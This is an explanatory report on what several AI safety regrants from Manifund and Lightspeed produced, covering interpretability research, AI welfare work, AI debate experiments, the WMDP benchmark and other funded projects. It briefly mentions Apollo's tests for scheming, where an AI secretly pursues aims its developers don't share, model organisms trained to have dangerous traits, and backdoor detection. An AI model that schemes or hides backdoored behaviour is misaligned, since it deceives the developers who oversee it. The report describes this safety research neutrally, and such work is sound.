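By 9 February 2024, Lin had spent all of his earlier funding and was paying for Neuronpedia himself while working on it more than 70 hours a week. He wanted $250,000 to run it for a year, a hundred times what Chen had given him. The LTFF funded him soon afterwards, and Manifund lists OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and SFF among later backers. Lin eventually closed his Manifund page because it was out of date, and thanked Manifund's team for being Neuronpedia's first donors.

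Neuronpedia is now open-source infrastructure, and Manifund says DeepMind and Anthropic use it. Chen considers the grant one of the most prescient he has made. He felt qualified to judge Lin's ability to build things, and he was right about it, but neither he nor Lin foresaw what the site would be for. The $2,500 paid for a demo that already existed, so its main effect could only have been on what Lin did next.

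### Five weeks on AI consciousness

Robert Long is a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. He has a doctorate from New York University and had led a research group on digital minds at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. When Becker offered him money in autumn 2023, he had just published a long report on AI consciousness and was busy with interviews, podcasts and a job search.

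Becker had heard Long wonder whether to ask an AI company for a desk and access to its models so he could run some experiments. Long had decided against it for the moment because he was busy and a similar request had been turned down. Becker found this "preposterous", given that Long was among the world's leading experts and thought AI systems might become conscious fairly soon. Becker wanted to pay Long to spend less time on publicity and job applications and more on research.

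In *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, Long proposed to write a strategy document for the field and spend more time on experimental projects. Moral patienthood means having interests that count morally, as a person or an animal does. Becker based his grant on the hours he wanted to free up. Publicity and job hunting took about 20 hours a week, or 100 hours over five weeks, which he rounded up to 120 to allow for expenses and underestimates. At $60 an hour, that came to $7,200. Other donors brought the total to $12,020, just above Long's $12,000 goal.

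Becker's public note on the grant gives several reasons to doubt it. He didn't think Long strictly needed the money, he could redirect only part of Long's working week, and he knew little about the subject. He also disclosed that the two had shared a house for a couple of months earlier that year, which was how he had found the opportunity. A reader can object to a regrantor paying a former housemate on his own judgement, but Becker would probably not have heard about Long's hesitation otherwise, and Long had not been planning to ask for funding.

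Long's final report arrived at least a year later. He called the grant "absolutely clutch" and said it allowed him to finish "Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports", a paper with Ethan Perez. A language model trained on human writing will talk about feelings whether or not it has any, so Long and Perez suggest first training models to answer questions about themselves whose answers researchers can check, then seeing whether that makes their answers to harder questions more trustworthy. Long said the paper had since led to a small research programme, and pointed to a 2024 paper by Binder and colleagues on whether language models can learn about themselves by introspection. His report doesn't mention the strategy document, and no public output from it was found.

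Becker had been less enthusiastic about another paper Long was already writing, with the philosopher Jeff Sebo, because it involved no experiments. Long kept working with Sebo anyway, and their work became an important part of what followed. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, or will pursue goals in a way that gives them moral significance, and that AI companies should start preparing now.

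By then Long had founded Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies the possible welfare of AI systems. Manifund says Eleos has raised more than $2 million and carried out the first welfare evaluation that a developer had officially commissioned for a leading AI model. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the evaluators looked for signs of what it might prefer and examined how it described its own experiences. Eleos still had a staff of only three when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Long for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in November 2025.

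The paper with Perez is the clearest result of the grant, because Long says so and Becker had asked for that kind of work. The grant's connection to Eleos is looser, because Long started Eleos about a year after the grant, which had paid for five weeks of his time, and he already had the expertise and contacts it would need.

### The unwritten review

Gleave's grant to Matthew Farrugia-Roberts is a useful comparison because Farrugia-Roberts wrote a frank report on a plan that didn't work out. He had written his master's thesis on neural networks in Melbourne and had already surveyed much of the literature on singular learning theory. In July 2023 Gleave wanted to help other alignment researchers learn the theory, which had suddenly become popular among them. Farrugia-Roberts's project, *Introductory resources for Singular Learning Theory*, received $10,530 from Gleave for six weeks' salary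 and $120 from other donors.

The theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, deals with models in which many settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour. This is very common in neural networks, but classical statistics usually assumes it doesn't happen. For example, suppose a tiny network has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its output is *a* × *b* × *x*. If the correct output is always zero, any setting with *a* = 0 or *b* = 0 is perfect, whatever the value of the other parameter.

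Bayesian statistics compares models using a score called the free energy, where lower is better. For a large number of data points, *n*, it is roughly:

*nL* + λ log *n*

*L* is the average error of the best parameter setting, and λ is the learning coefficient, which is unrelated to the λ in the SAE formula. In classical models, the learning coefficient is half the number of parameters, which would be 1 for the tiny network. Watanabe's theory gives ½, so the network is effectively simpler than a classical model with two parameters. Researchers hope that measuring the learning coefficient during training will show when a network's internal structure changes.

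Gleave was unsure the theory would explain deep networks and even less sure it would help with alignment. He noted that grand theories of deep learning appear regularly and rarely achieve much. He paid the full amount Farrugia-Roberts had asked for, equivalent to $91,260 a year, but said he generally wanted independent researchers to earn less than employees of alignment organisations, where mentoring makes people more productive. Chen said he shared the instinct that independent work was usually the worse option. Habryka had argued the opposite at the LTFF.

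By the end of the six weeks, Farrugia-Roberts had recruited some co-authors and sketched a review, but had written hardly any of it. He spent much of the time repeating an earlier experiment on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, and teaching local alignment researchers to run experiments on computer chips that Google lets researchers use for free. The repeated experiment became the starting point for a joint paper, "The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning", which describes how in-context learning develops in distinct stages during training.

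The recipient judged the project unsuccessful because the promised review didn't exist. He had made the review the centre of the public proposal because it was what most excited Gleave, but he said his own main aim had been to fill a six-week gap between two jobs and do something useful for alignment. The grant did fairly well by that standard. The plan didn't include in-context learning, but the paper on it seems to have reached a journal, since the ML Anthology, an online index of machine learning research, lists a 2025 article by the same group called "Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers".

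Farrugia-Roberts moved to David Krueger's AI safety lab immediately after the grant and began a doctorate at Oxford in 2024. He kept some interest in the original idea, and in a 2026 Manifund comment he says he is now steering the development of introductory material on singular learning theory with Iliad, a mathematical alignment research organisation.

### Students and small sums

Becker also made two grants to students who he said would not have asked for money without his encouragement. Zhonghao He, a master's student in Cambridge, wanted to identify which neuroscience methods could help people understand artificial neural networks. Becker gave him $1,750, and further donations brought the total to $5,950. In a public comment, Zhonghao He said that two researchers he called Wes and Cas had been very helpful, and that he would concentrate on a preprint and decide later whether to submit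 to *Nature*.

The preprint, *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024), appeared in August 2024. It groups the tools of both fields by the question they answer: what a system does, which procedure it follows, or how its physical parts carry out that procedure. Its more than a dozen co-authors include Wes Gurnee and Stephen Casper, almost certainly the Wes and Cas mentioned in the comment. The paper closely matches the plan, so the grant very probably supported it, though $5,950 can have paid for only a small part of so many people's work.

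There is much less public record of what Alexa Pan's grant produced. Becker and another regrantor, Renan Araujo, had invited nine people recommended by a trusted contact to apply for what they called the Aurora Scholarship. It offered Chinese citizens and people who had lived in China $2,400 to $4,800 for a project on AI safety or governance. Pan, a physics and philosophy student at Yale, proposed an explainer on CNCERT/CC, China's national centre for responding to cyber emergencies, and each regrantor gave her $1,500. Manifund highlighted the grant in its 2023 review as an example of regrantors looking for good people instead of waiting for applications.

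More than a year later, all $3,000 was still in Pan's Manifund account. Her payment record shows that she eventually withdrew it, but it includes no closing report, and no public output was found. She may have written the explainer and shared it privately, and a $3,000 grant to a student can also be worthwhile if it helps her decide what to work on. Becker has not claimed the $2,500 for the forecasting news site, and it is similarly unclear whether the site was built.

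Lawrence Chan avoided part of this problem by doing the work first. In *Exploring novel research directions in prosaic AI alignment*, he planned the equivalent of three months' full-time research on making AI systems built with current methods safe. He paid for it himself, which few students could afford to do, hoping that someone would reimburse him if it went well. He later posted about his results and how his plans had changed.

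How much the public can learn about a regrant depends heavily on the recipient. Bloom sent Abramovitch monthly updates and wrote a detailed public report, while Long wrote only a few sentences, after more than a year. Manifund acknowledged in its 2023 review that regrantors and recipients usually had little contact after a grant was made, and that Manifund itself gave recipients no further support. It considered encouraging regrantors to check in with recipients every month, which might also have produced a fuller record of the smaller grants.

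## What did Manifund regrants to new teams and shared projects produce?

Manifund's regrantors put most of their money into teams. Five of their larger commitments, totalling about $1.1 million, paid for an untested research idea, computing for a group of junior researchers, a new organisation that tests AI models, a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and a newsletter about China. Each grant's effect depends on what the recipients already had.

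| Recipient | Amount | Regrantors | What existed before the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jesse Hoogland's team, later Timaeus | $143,000 | Hubinger, Kidd, Weinberg, Abramovitch | A research plan and no funding |
| Ethan Perez's collaborators | $400,000 | Aschenbrenner | Four projects and 11 researchers |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | Hume, Hubinger, Abramovitch | Eight staff and about $2 million |
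| WMDP benchmark | $190,000 | Hendrycks | A research project by two students |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000 | Becker, Hubinger | A part-time newsletter with a budget of $35,000 a year |

### Watching a network develop

In the summer of 2023, Hoogland and three colleagues asked for six months' funding to test whether developmental interpretability was workable. This approach tries to understand a neural network by studying how its parts form during training, whereas mechanistic interpretability usually starts with the finished network and tries to work out what its parts do.

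The team thought that much of a network's structure forms in phase transitions, fairly sudden changes like water freezing. If that is right, researchers might notice a dangerous ability or goal while it is forming and change the training in time. Timaeus, the organisation that grew out of the project, acknowledged the main objection, which was that phase transitions do happen in neural networks but nobody knew how common they were or whether they were a good target for alignment research.

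In their Manifund proposal, Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden promised papers. They wanted to finish analyzing a toy network, repeat the analysis on a small language model, and then look for transitions in a wider range of models. They also planned a confidential assessment of whether the research could speed up AI capabilities. They had already run a conference on singular learning theory and alignment, with about 40 people in person and 140 online, but they had no money for the research, and their applications to Lightspeed and SFF were pending.

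Hubinger gave the first $100,000. He had mentored Hoogland in MATS and knew the work of others on the team, so he needed little time to form a view. Three more regrantors and a few small donors brought the total to $144,650.

Chen, Lau and colleagues first studied a toy network, in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). The network compresses six numbers into two, then estimates the original six from those two. One can draw its main weights as six arrows on a flat page, and in the most important arrangements the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five of the inputs and leaves out the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six.

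The hexagon makes smaller errors than the pentagon, with a loss of 0.048 against 0.069, but it is more complex, with a learning coefficient of 8.5 against 7. The free energy, *nL* + λ log *n*, combines error and complexity, and lower is better. With 100 data points, it is about 39 for the pentagon and 44 for the hexagon, so Bayesian learning favours the pentagon. With 10,000, it is about 752 for the pentagon and 560 for the hexagon, so Bayesian learning favours the hexagon by a wide margin. The preference switches somewhere in between, and Chen and colleagues confirmed the switch in experiments.

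Developers train commercial AI models by adjusting the weights in many small steps, each meant to reduce the loss, not by Bayesian statistics. Chen and colleagues found that this ordinary training passed through the same polygons, and that each sudden fall in the loss came with a rise in the estimated learning coefficient. They hypothesized that a Bayesian transition underlies each transition in ordinary training, but the evidence came from a tiny network.

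Their paper appeared in October 2023, about two months after the regrant, but the team had presented preliminary results before applying. Hoogland counts the paper as the first of the project's goals, though the grant can only have helped the team finish it.

### Five stages in a small language model

The second paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), tested the idea on something closer to a real language model. The team trained a two-layer model with about 3 million parameters on ordinary text, and a model with about 50,000 parameters to solve simple regression problems from examples in its prompt. This is the in-context learning paper, since retitled, that Farrugia-Roberts joined during his six weeks on Gleave's grant. He led the writing of its current version.

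Hoogland and colleagues estimated the learning coefficient at many points during training. At each point, a program tried out slightly different weights, favouring those with a low loss, and compared their average loss with that of the current weights:

λ̂ = *nβ* × (average loss of nearby weights − loss of current weights)

Here *n* is the number of data points and *β* controls how strongly the program favours a low loss. If many nearby settings work about as well as the current one, the difference is small and so is the estimate. The paper calls such a network more "degenerate", in the mathematical sense.

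The estimate rose and fell during training, with short plateaus in between. Hoogland and colleagues used the plateaus to divide the training into stages, and then checked whether the model had learned something new in each. The language model had five stages:

- In the first 900 steps, it learned which token tends to follow which.
- By step 6,500, it had learned common phrases of three or four tokens and begun to use the position of each token in the text.
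- By step 8,500, some of its attention heads, the parts that look back at earlier text, had begun to specialise in the token just before the current one.
- By step 17,000, other heads had learned to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once and "Harry" comes up again, such a head helps the model predict "Potter".
- In the last stage, the researchers found no significant change.

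Other researchers already knew that models of this kind form the pattern-copying heads in the fourth stage, so the experiment partly tested whether the new method could find a known event. It did, and nobody had to specify what to look for. Standard measures of loss curvature did not clearly show the stage boundaries in the regression model. Training runs with different random starting points gave similar stages.

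The regression model also had five stages. During the second, it learned to use the examples in its prompt. In the third and fourth, it got better at typical problems but worse at ones with unusually large numbers, while its learning coefficient fell. The idea that a network grows more complex as it becomes more accurate doesn't explain why it would become simpler during training. Hoogland and colleagues call this an open problem. They also had not shown that changes in the coefficient cause changes in the model, or the reverse, and they describe their results as two case studies and "preliminary evidence" of a link.

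Hoogland was more confident in his closing report to Manifund. He called the project a "major success" and said that the main predictions had been validated in a number of different settings. He also admitted that one planned step, classifying the weights at each transition, was still to come, and he didn't mention the confidential risk assessment. The grant was meant to test whether the research was worth continuing, and the papers give good reason to continue. They don't settle how common such transitions are in large models, which was the subject of the main objection at the start.

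Jesse Richardson reviewed the grant for Manifund in 2025 in *What makes a good "regrant"?* and agreed that developmental interpretability had proved worth pursuing. But he called his understanding of it shallow and said he wasn't well placed to predict its success. Other people also took it up, which is a better sign than his judgment. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time researchers work in the area.

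### From six months to $160 million

Hoogland's team launched Timaeus in October 2023. They had been planning it since June, before they received the regrant, which was their first money for research. According to Manifund, SFF followed with $455,000 later that autumn. The team raised about $600,000 that year, roughly a quarter of it through Manifund.

In February 2024, Timaeus had only enough money to last until October and paid its staff well below the usual rates in AI safety. It asked Manifund for $670,000 more to apply its methods to practical safety problems, and received $80,680.

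Hoogland's August 2026 final report on this second grant covers its four planned projects. The team studied how to tell models that had memorised a test from models that understood it. It never published the study, but some of the ideas went into a paper that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) funded. The team did not build the planned detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, though somebody else succeeded with a closely related method. Work on how training favours simple solutions led to a position paper and contributed to a later paper on correcting biases in reward models, which score an AI system's answers during training. The team dropped the fourth project, on tricking models with very long prompts. Hoogland attributed these changes to the missing money and to priorities that shifted as the research went on.

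A larger funder, Coefficient Giving, made grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus merged with researchers from AISI's Alignment Team to form Resolution, a nonprofit that initially launched as Sequent. Four of its seven founders came from Timaeus: Hoogland, Murfet, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, leads Resolution's research directors.

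Before anyone trains a superhuman AI system, Resolution wants better reasons to expect that the system will be safe. Its founders plan to pursue several theories at once and use AI to speed up the research. They see Timaeus's work as one part of this. It might show which points in training most affect a model's later behaviour, but it can't establish what that behaviour should be. To work that out, the founders hope to use methods from AISI's work, such as debate between AI systems.

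Coefficient Giving is initially funding all of this. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the grant into $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, and it includes a small budget for Resolution to make regrants itself. Manifund has estimated a 53-fold return on its regrant to Timaeus based on the $160 million, though that money is for a much larger plan than the one Manifund's regrantors backed.

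Hoogland says the regrant let his team start months earlier than they otherwise would have. He is also fairly sure that the public record of their backers helped persuade SFF and other funders. Richardson thinks the team would probably have found the later money anyway. They had already applied to SFF when Hubinger gave his $100,000, so the regrant most likely gave them a head start of several months and strengthened their application.

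The scientific results are more modest than the funding. In 2023 the team expected new techniques for alignment within two years. When Resolution launched in 2026, its founders wrote that no existing theory-focused nonprofit had yet affected how deep learning works at the scale of the most advanced models. Timaeus had by then made a real advance, though only in measurement. It could estimate learning coefficients in models with billions of parameters, about a thousand times larger than the language model in the 2024 paper.

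### Computing for debates between AI systems

Aschenbrenner's $400,000 went to projects that were already running. The Manifund proposal, *4 different projects*, lists 11 full-time researchers supervised by Perez, eight from MATS and three from universities. They were studying debate between AI systems, failures caused by training on human feedback, whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches an answer, and "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous trait to study it. The proposal was for more computing money, which a nonprofit called FAR would administer.

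Aschenbrenner expected much of the benefit to come from training junior researchers. He gave $200,000 at first and another $200,000 two months later, after seeing their progress and learning that they were still short of money.

The debate project led to a paper. As AI systems become better than people at more tasks, people will find it harder to check the systems' answers. In 2018, Irving and two colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. The judge might not be able to find the right answer alone, but could perhaps recognise the better argument.

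In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with hard questions about science fiction stories. For each question, one debater defended the correct answer and another defended a tempting wrong one. Both could read the story, but the judge could not. The debaters argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, and could quote from the story. A program marked which quotations were genuine.

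For comparison, some judges heard from only one AI system, called a consultant, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. Others saw only the question and the two answers.

| What the judge had | AI judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

People who had read the stories scored 89% in earlier research, although Khan and colleagues think readers would have done better on the questions selected for their study. The human results come from 953 judgements in the final test. In some debates, the judges could question the debaters, which surprisingly made no difference to their accuracy.

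Khan and colleagues then made the AI systems more persuasive. In one method, a model wrote up to 16 versions of each argument and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. This takes far more computing than writing a single answer, which helps explain why the group needed money. Judges became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were, because the debaters improved more when they argued for the right answer than for the wrong one.

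This matters because nobody has to know the right answer in advance to use the method. Developers could train debaters simply to win, and the judges would still become more accurate, at least in this experiment. Earlier studies had found little or no benefit from debates between language models on such questions.

The experiment's conditions favored debate in several ways. The debaters knew more than the judge but didn't reason much better, as a superhuman system might. The judge could rely on the genuine quotations, and without them a dishonest debater could have invented a different story. Khan and colleagues used models that developers had already trained to be fairly honest, and the researchers don't know whether debate would work with models that try to deceive.

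In their acknowledgements, Khan and colleagues thank FAR for additional funding but don't mention Manifund. MATS paid two of the lead authors for part of the project. FAR administered Aschenbrenner's grant, and debate was one of the four projects in the proposal, so some of his money very probably paid for the experiments.

Before Aschenbrenner's regrant, Open Philanthropy had given FAR $425,800 for an earlier group of projects under Perez, and it later added $463,693 over 18 months. Aschenbrenner was adding money to an established research group, but at a time when a lack of computing power was holding it back. The projects would have existed without him, probably with fewer or smaller experiments.

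### A test of dangerous knowledge

In January 2024, Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave $190,000 to a project by a doctoral student and an undergraduate. They used the money to pay consultants to develop 3,600 questions about knowledge that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks. If all the money went to the questions, they cost about $53 each.

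The result was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). A model that answers its questions well has some of the knowledge a person would need to build such a weapon. The benchmark uses this knowledge as a proxy because no one can safely test how much a model helps by letting someone try to build a weapon with it.

Researchers use WMDP mainly to test unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model after training. They ask the model WMDP's questions before and after unlearning. Its score should drop sharply, while its scores in ordinary subjects should stay about the same, because the model still needs general knowledge, such as basic biology, to be useful. A low WMDP score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because a determined user may still be able to recover it.

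Manifund calls WMDP the standard benchmark for dangerous knowledge in unlearning research, and Hendrycks is proud of it too. Richardson criticised another of Hendrycks's regrants, which went to a publication Hendrycks was leading. Hendrycks replied that WMDP would be a fairer example of a regrantor funding work close to his own, because people had had more time to judge it.

The students already had a project, but the grant paid experts to write the questions, which were its main part. Without this or similar funding, the students would have needed to write the questions themselves or find experts willing to work for free. Hendrycks was one of three regrantors who hurried to use up their budgets at the end of 2023. This grant may have been one of those late decisions, and if so, at least one of them turned out well.

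### Apollo and ChinaTalk

Apollo Research, which launched in May 2023 with eight people, needed Manifund's money least. Open Philanthropy and SFF had given it about $2 million before the first regrant in August. By December, regrantors had given it a total of $335,000, about a sixth of that earlier funding.

Apollo now has around 40 staff, according to Manifund, and has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. Manifund also credits it with the first experimental tests for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims that its developers don't share. These are substantial achievements, but the regrants topped up the funding of an organisation that was already hiring and had persuaded two of the field's largest funders to support it. They may have given it more time before it next had to raise money.

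Manifund finds the Apollo grant less exciting than some of the others on its list of successes. In 2025 it wrote that an organisation that has raised more than $1 million probably has a public track record and people to do its fundraising, so the large funders should already know about it. Apollo had raised more than that before it received anything from a regrantor.

Jordan Schneider and Caithrin Rintoul ran ChinaTalk part-time as a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, and Schneider supported himself with paid consulting. Becker and Hubinger gave ChinaTalk about $38,000 between September 2023 and August 2024, slightly more than its annual budget. Manifund says this was the project's first outside funding.

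Becker thought ChinaTalk had trouble raising money because of its subject. Philanthropists were wary of China, partly for political reasons and partly because they knew little about it, and advertisers could be nervous too. Schneider had hoped to live on subscriptions alone. He also wanted to hire a full-time researcher on China and AI safety, who he believed would be the only person in the English-speaking world with that job.

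The regrants let Schneider do less consulting. By spring 2025, ChinaTalk had grown from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers and had published an English translation of an interview with Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Richardson was impressed that ChinaTalk had been covering DeepSeek well before January 2025, when the company's progress surprised most Western readers and disrupted the stock market. That surprise may also explain some of the new subscribers, since it suddenly gave anyone already writing about DeepSeek a much larger potential audience.

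ChinaTalk has since hired five full-time staff and received money from Coefficient Giving and others. The newsletter existed before Manifund and would probably have continued without it. The regrants funded its founder's time when few other funders were interested, and for an organisation with $35,000 a year, even a small grant could noticeably increase how much he wrote.

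## Who received Lightspeed Grants, and what can be traced to them?

The fullest list of Lightspeed's awards is a table that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published with its own grants for the second half of 2023. Tallinn, the largest funder of both rounds, had asked SFF to include them. For most of Lightspeed's awards, the table gives only a short title and an amount. Lightspeed has no equivalent of Manifund's public project pages, which give the recipient's name and plan for every project Manifund funded and often include a closing report.

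### How to read the table

Each Lightspeed entry lists the total award, with the first of its two tranches in brackets. "Shai Interpretability Research", for example, is listed as $75,500 ($57,500), so the second tranche was $18,000. Bloom's entry is $52,000 ($0), so his whole award came in the second tranche.

The first tranches add up to about $5.67 million, fairly close to the $5 million Lightspeed had announced. The second tranches add another $3.95 million. Habryka later explained that more money came in after the first decisions, and that Lightspeed then reversed some rejections. This probably accounts for the 27 awards with nothing in the first tranche, which total $1.92 million. Lightspeed may therefore have rejected Bloom at first. The other $2.04 million in second tranches increased the awards of 51 recipients who already had first-tranche money.

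Four of the entries overlap with speculation grants. Orthogonal, an alignment research group, is listed at $493,000, split into a first tranche of $438,000 and a second of $55,000, but it had also won a speculation grant of $275,000. Under SFF's rules, the second tranche counted as part of the speculation grant, so Orthogonal received $713,000 in all, from the speculation grant and the first tranche. Across the four entries, the overlap was about $451,000 of Lightspeed's $9.62 million, so Lightspeed added about $9.17 million.

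### Who got the money

Lightspeed funded 95 of about 600 applications, or about one in six, with a median award of $54,900. Applicants had asked for around $150 million in total, and Lightspeed awarded only 6% of that. Habryka thought that $15 million to $20 million of the requests met the standard he had used at SFF and the LTFF, so even with the extra money, Lightspeed turned down a good deal that he would once have funded.

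| Type of award | Number | Total | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations with a stated purpose | 27 | $4.94 million | $166,000 |
| Awards titled with a surname | 50 | $3.87 million | $51,300 |
| Other projects and groups | 18 | $0.81 million | $28,500 |

The five largest awards went to Orthogonal, FAR ($472,577), a project called "Schnabel AI Safety Litigation" ($404,200), Palisade Research ($401,627) and the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience ($339,900). The ten largest awards made up 37% of the money. Some of the organisations that received grants were themselves funders or training programmes, including the LTFF, which received $197,659.

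Awards with a surname in the title didn't always go to researchers. Two of the 50 awards were for campaigns for a moratorium on AI, one was for translations, and another was called "Van Nostrand Vegan Nutrition". Judging by the titles, roughly 20 were for technical safety research, and these total about $1.9 million, a fifth of what Lightspeed awarded. That is more than Manifund's entire technical safety spending in 2023, at most about a third of which went to individuals. Lightspeed was probably by far the larger source of money for individual safety researchers, though what they did with the money is much harder to trace.

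### The announcement that never came

The table lists the receiving charity and the purpose of 68 of the 95 awards as "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement". A copy from January 2026, more than two years after the round, still had those words, and a general web search found no such announcement. The 68 awards are worth $4.68 million, almost half the total. They include every award with a surname in its title and some to established groups, such as Arb Research and PauseAI.

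Because these awards are listed without a first name, a plan or an end date, only a statement from the recipient or the funder can safely connect one to a piece of work. For example, Hoogland's paper on stages of training has a second author named Wang, but the surname is too common to show that this person received the $244,500 award listed as "Wang AI Safety Research".

Organisations' Lightspeed awards can also be credited to another funder. Manifund describes the $455,000 that Timaeus received in autumn 2023 as an SFF grant, but the table lists $29,400 from Lightspeed and $426,000 from SFF, a total of $455,400.

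### Nine research awards

The nine awards below are a non-random sample of the research awards, chosen because their titles or recipients suggested that published work might exist.

| Title in the table | Total | First tranche | Work that a recipient links to Lightspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's Trajectory Models Study | $52,000 | $0 | Six more months of independent research |
| Shai Interpretability Research | $75,500 | $57,500 | Paper on how transformers represent beliefs |
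| Nabeshima Interpretability Study | $88,900 | $69,900 | Matryoshka sparse autoencoders |
| Farnik Interpretability | $60,000 | $60,000 | Not checked |
| Hebbar Cognition Theory | $269,200 | $203,200 | Not checked |
| Payor Alignment Research | $266,000 | $210,000 | Not checked |
| Khan AI Debate Oversight | $20,000 | $0 | Not checked |
| Thibodeau Alignment Research | $88,000 | $71,000 | Not checked |
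| Shard Theory Model Internals | $116,500 | $96,500 | Not checked |

Three of the nine recipients have connected their work to Lightspeed. Their awards total $216,400, about a fifth of the money in the sample. The other six may have produced just as much, but finding out would require going through each recipient's publications. Among those six, the title of Khan's grant matches the debate experiments that Aschenbrenner helped fund on Manifund, and the title of Farnik's matches Lucy Farnik's interpretability project there. Neither match proves what the Lightspeed money paid for.

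Bloom's award is named after trajectory models, but by early 2024 he had dropped them to work on sparse autoencoders. The other two traced awards led to results that can be described in some detail.

### What a transformer believes

Adam Shai studied what information a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, represents as it processes text. In a 2024 LessWrong post, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, he wrote that the work began with a Lightspeed grant and continued at PIBBSS, an AI safety research organisation. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) then published a paper with the same title.

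The team trained small transformers on artificial languages whose rules it knew completely, so it could calculate what an ideal reader would believe at every point and look for representations of those beliefs inside the model.

One of these languages repeats three steps: a 0, a 1, and a coin toss that gives either. Someone who starts reading at a random point doesn't know which step comes next. If the first token is a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the coin toss, so the reader should put the chance that a coin toss comes next at two thirds. If the second token is also a 1, it must be the coin toss, so the next token must be 0.

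Let *η* be the list of probabilities that the process is at each step. For each token *x*, a table *T*ₓ gives the chance of producing *x* while moving from one step to another. An ideal reader who sees *x* updates *η* to:

*η′* = *ηT*ₓ / (sum of the entries of *ηT*ₓ)

Multiplying by the table favours the steps that could have produced the token, and dividing makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

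Two beliefs can lead to the same prediction for the next token. After "01", an ideal reader knows that a coin toss comes next. After "10", the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The chance of a 1 is one half in both cases. But the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 75% chance of being 1 in the second, so a model that stored only its prediction for the next token would do worse one step later. Shai and colleagues therefore expected transformers to represent the full belief, even though developers train them only to predict the next token.

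For the main experiment, the team used another language with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. When the team plotted all the beliefs an ideal reader could reach, the points formed a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. This was a good test because a model was unlikely to contain such an intricate shape by accident.

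The transformer had four layers and passed a list of 64 numbers, called the residual stream, from one layer to the next. The team used linear regression to find the flat projection of those numbers that best matched the ideal reader's beliefs, and the projection showed the predicted fractal.

A regression with 64 inputs is flexible enough to find patterns that aren't there, so the team ran several checks. The fractal was absent early in training and appeared gradually. A regression fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When the team shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched their texts, the regression put every point in the centre of the triangle.

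The team also tested whether the model stored more than its next prediction. In a third language, two random bits come before a bit that shows whether they differ. An ideal reader can reach 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The distances between the model's representations of these beliefs closely followed the distances between the beliefs themselves (R² = 0.95) and followed the differences between next-token predictions much less (R² = 0.31). The full pattern appeared only when the team combined all the layers, probably because, just before making a prediction, the model can discard distinctions that are no longer needed.

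Shai and colleagues acknowledge that these languages are small, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A commercial model has more than 50,000 tokens, and an ideal reader of English would need far more probabilities than a residual stream could hold separately. A real language model would have to compress its beliefs, and the paper doesn't show how. The experiments also found the beliefs without showing how the model updates them. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, including Shai, made some progress on this in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025). They adapted the equations for ideal prediction to the limits of a transformer's attention heads, and could then predict details of how the network updates its beliefs.

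Shai and Paul Riechers used the first result to start Simplex, an organisation that now studies how AI systems represent the world and why they behave as they do. They had already raised money for it when they published the post.

Lightspeed's money helped at the start, according to Shai, but several other programmes also contributed. Riechers was at MATS for part of the project, and PIBBSS supported the rest of Shai's work. PIBBSS received $186,000 from Tallinn through SFF in the same half-year, so Tallinn may have helped pay for the project through both Lightspeed and PIBBSS.

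### Fitting small ideas inside large ones

Noa Nabeshima credits Lightspeed with making a new kind of sparse autoencoder possible. Giving a sparse autoencoder more features lets it capture finer details, but Nabeshima found that the broader features then fail to activate on some inputs they should cover.

The experiments used a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, which was active on "she", "her", "girl" and women's names. An SAE with 1,000 features had almost the same feature, but it was often inactive on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own features. A researcher looking at the larger SAE could wrongly conclude that the model didn't treat Lily as a female name.

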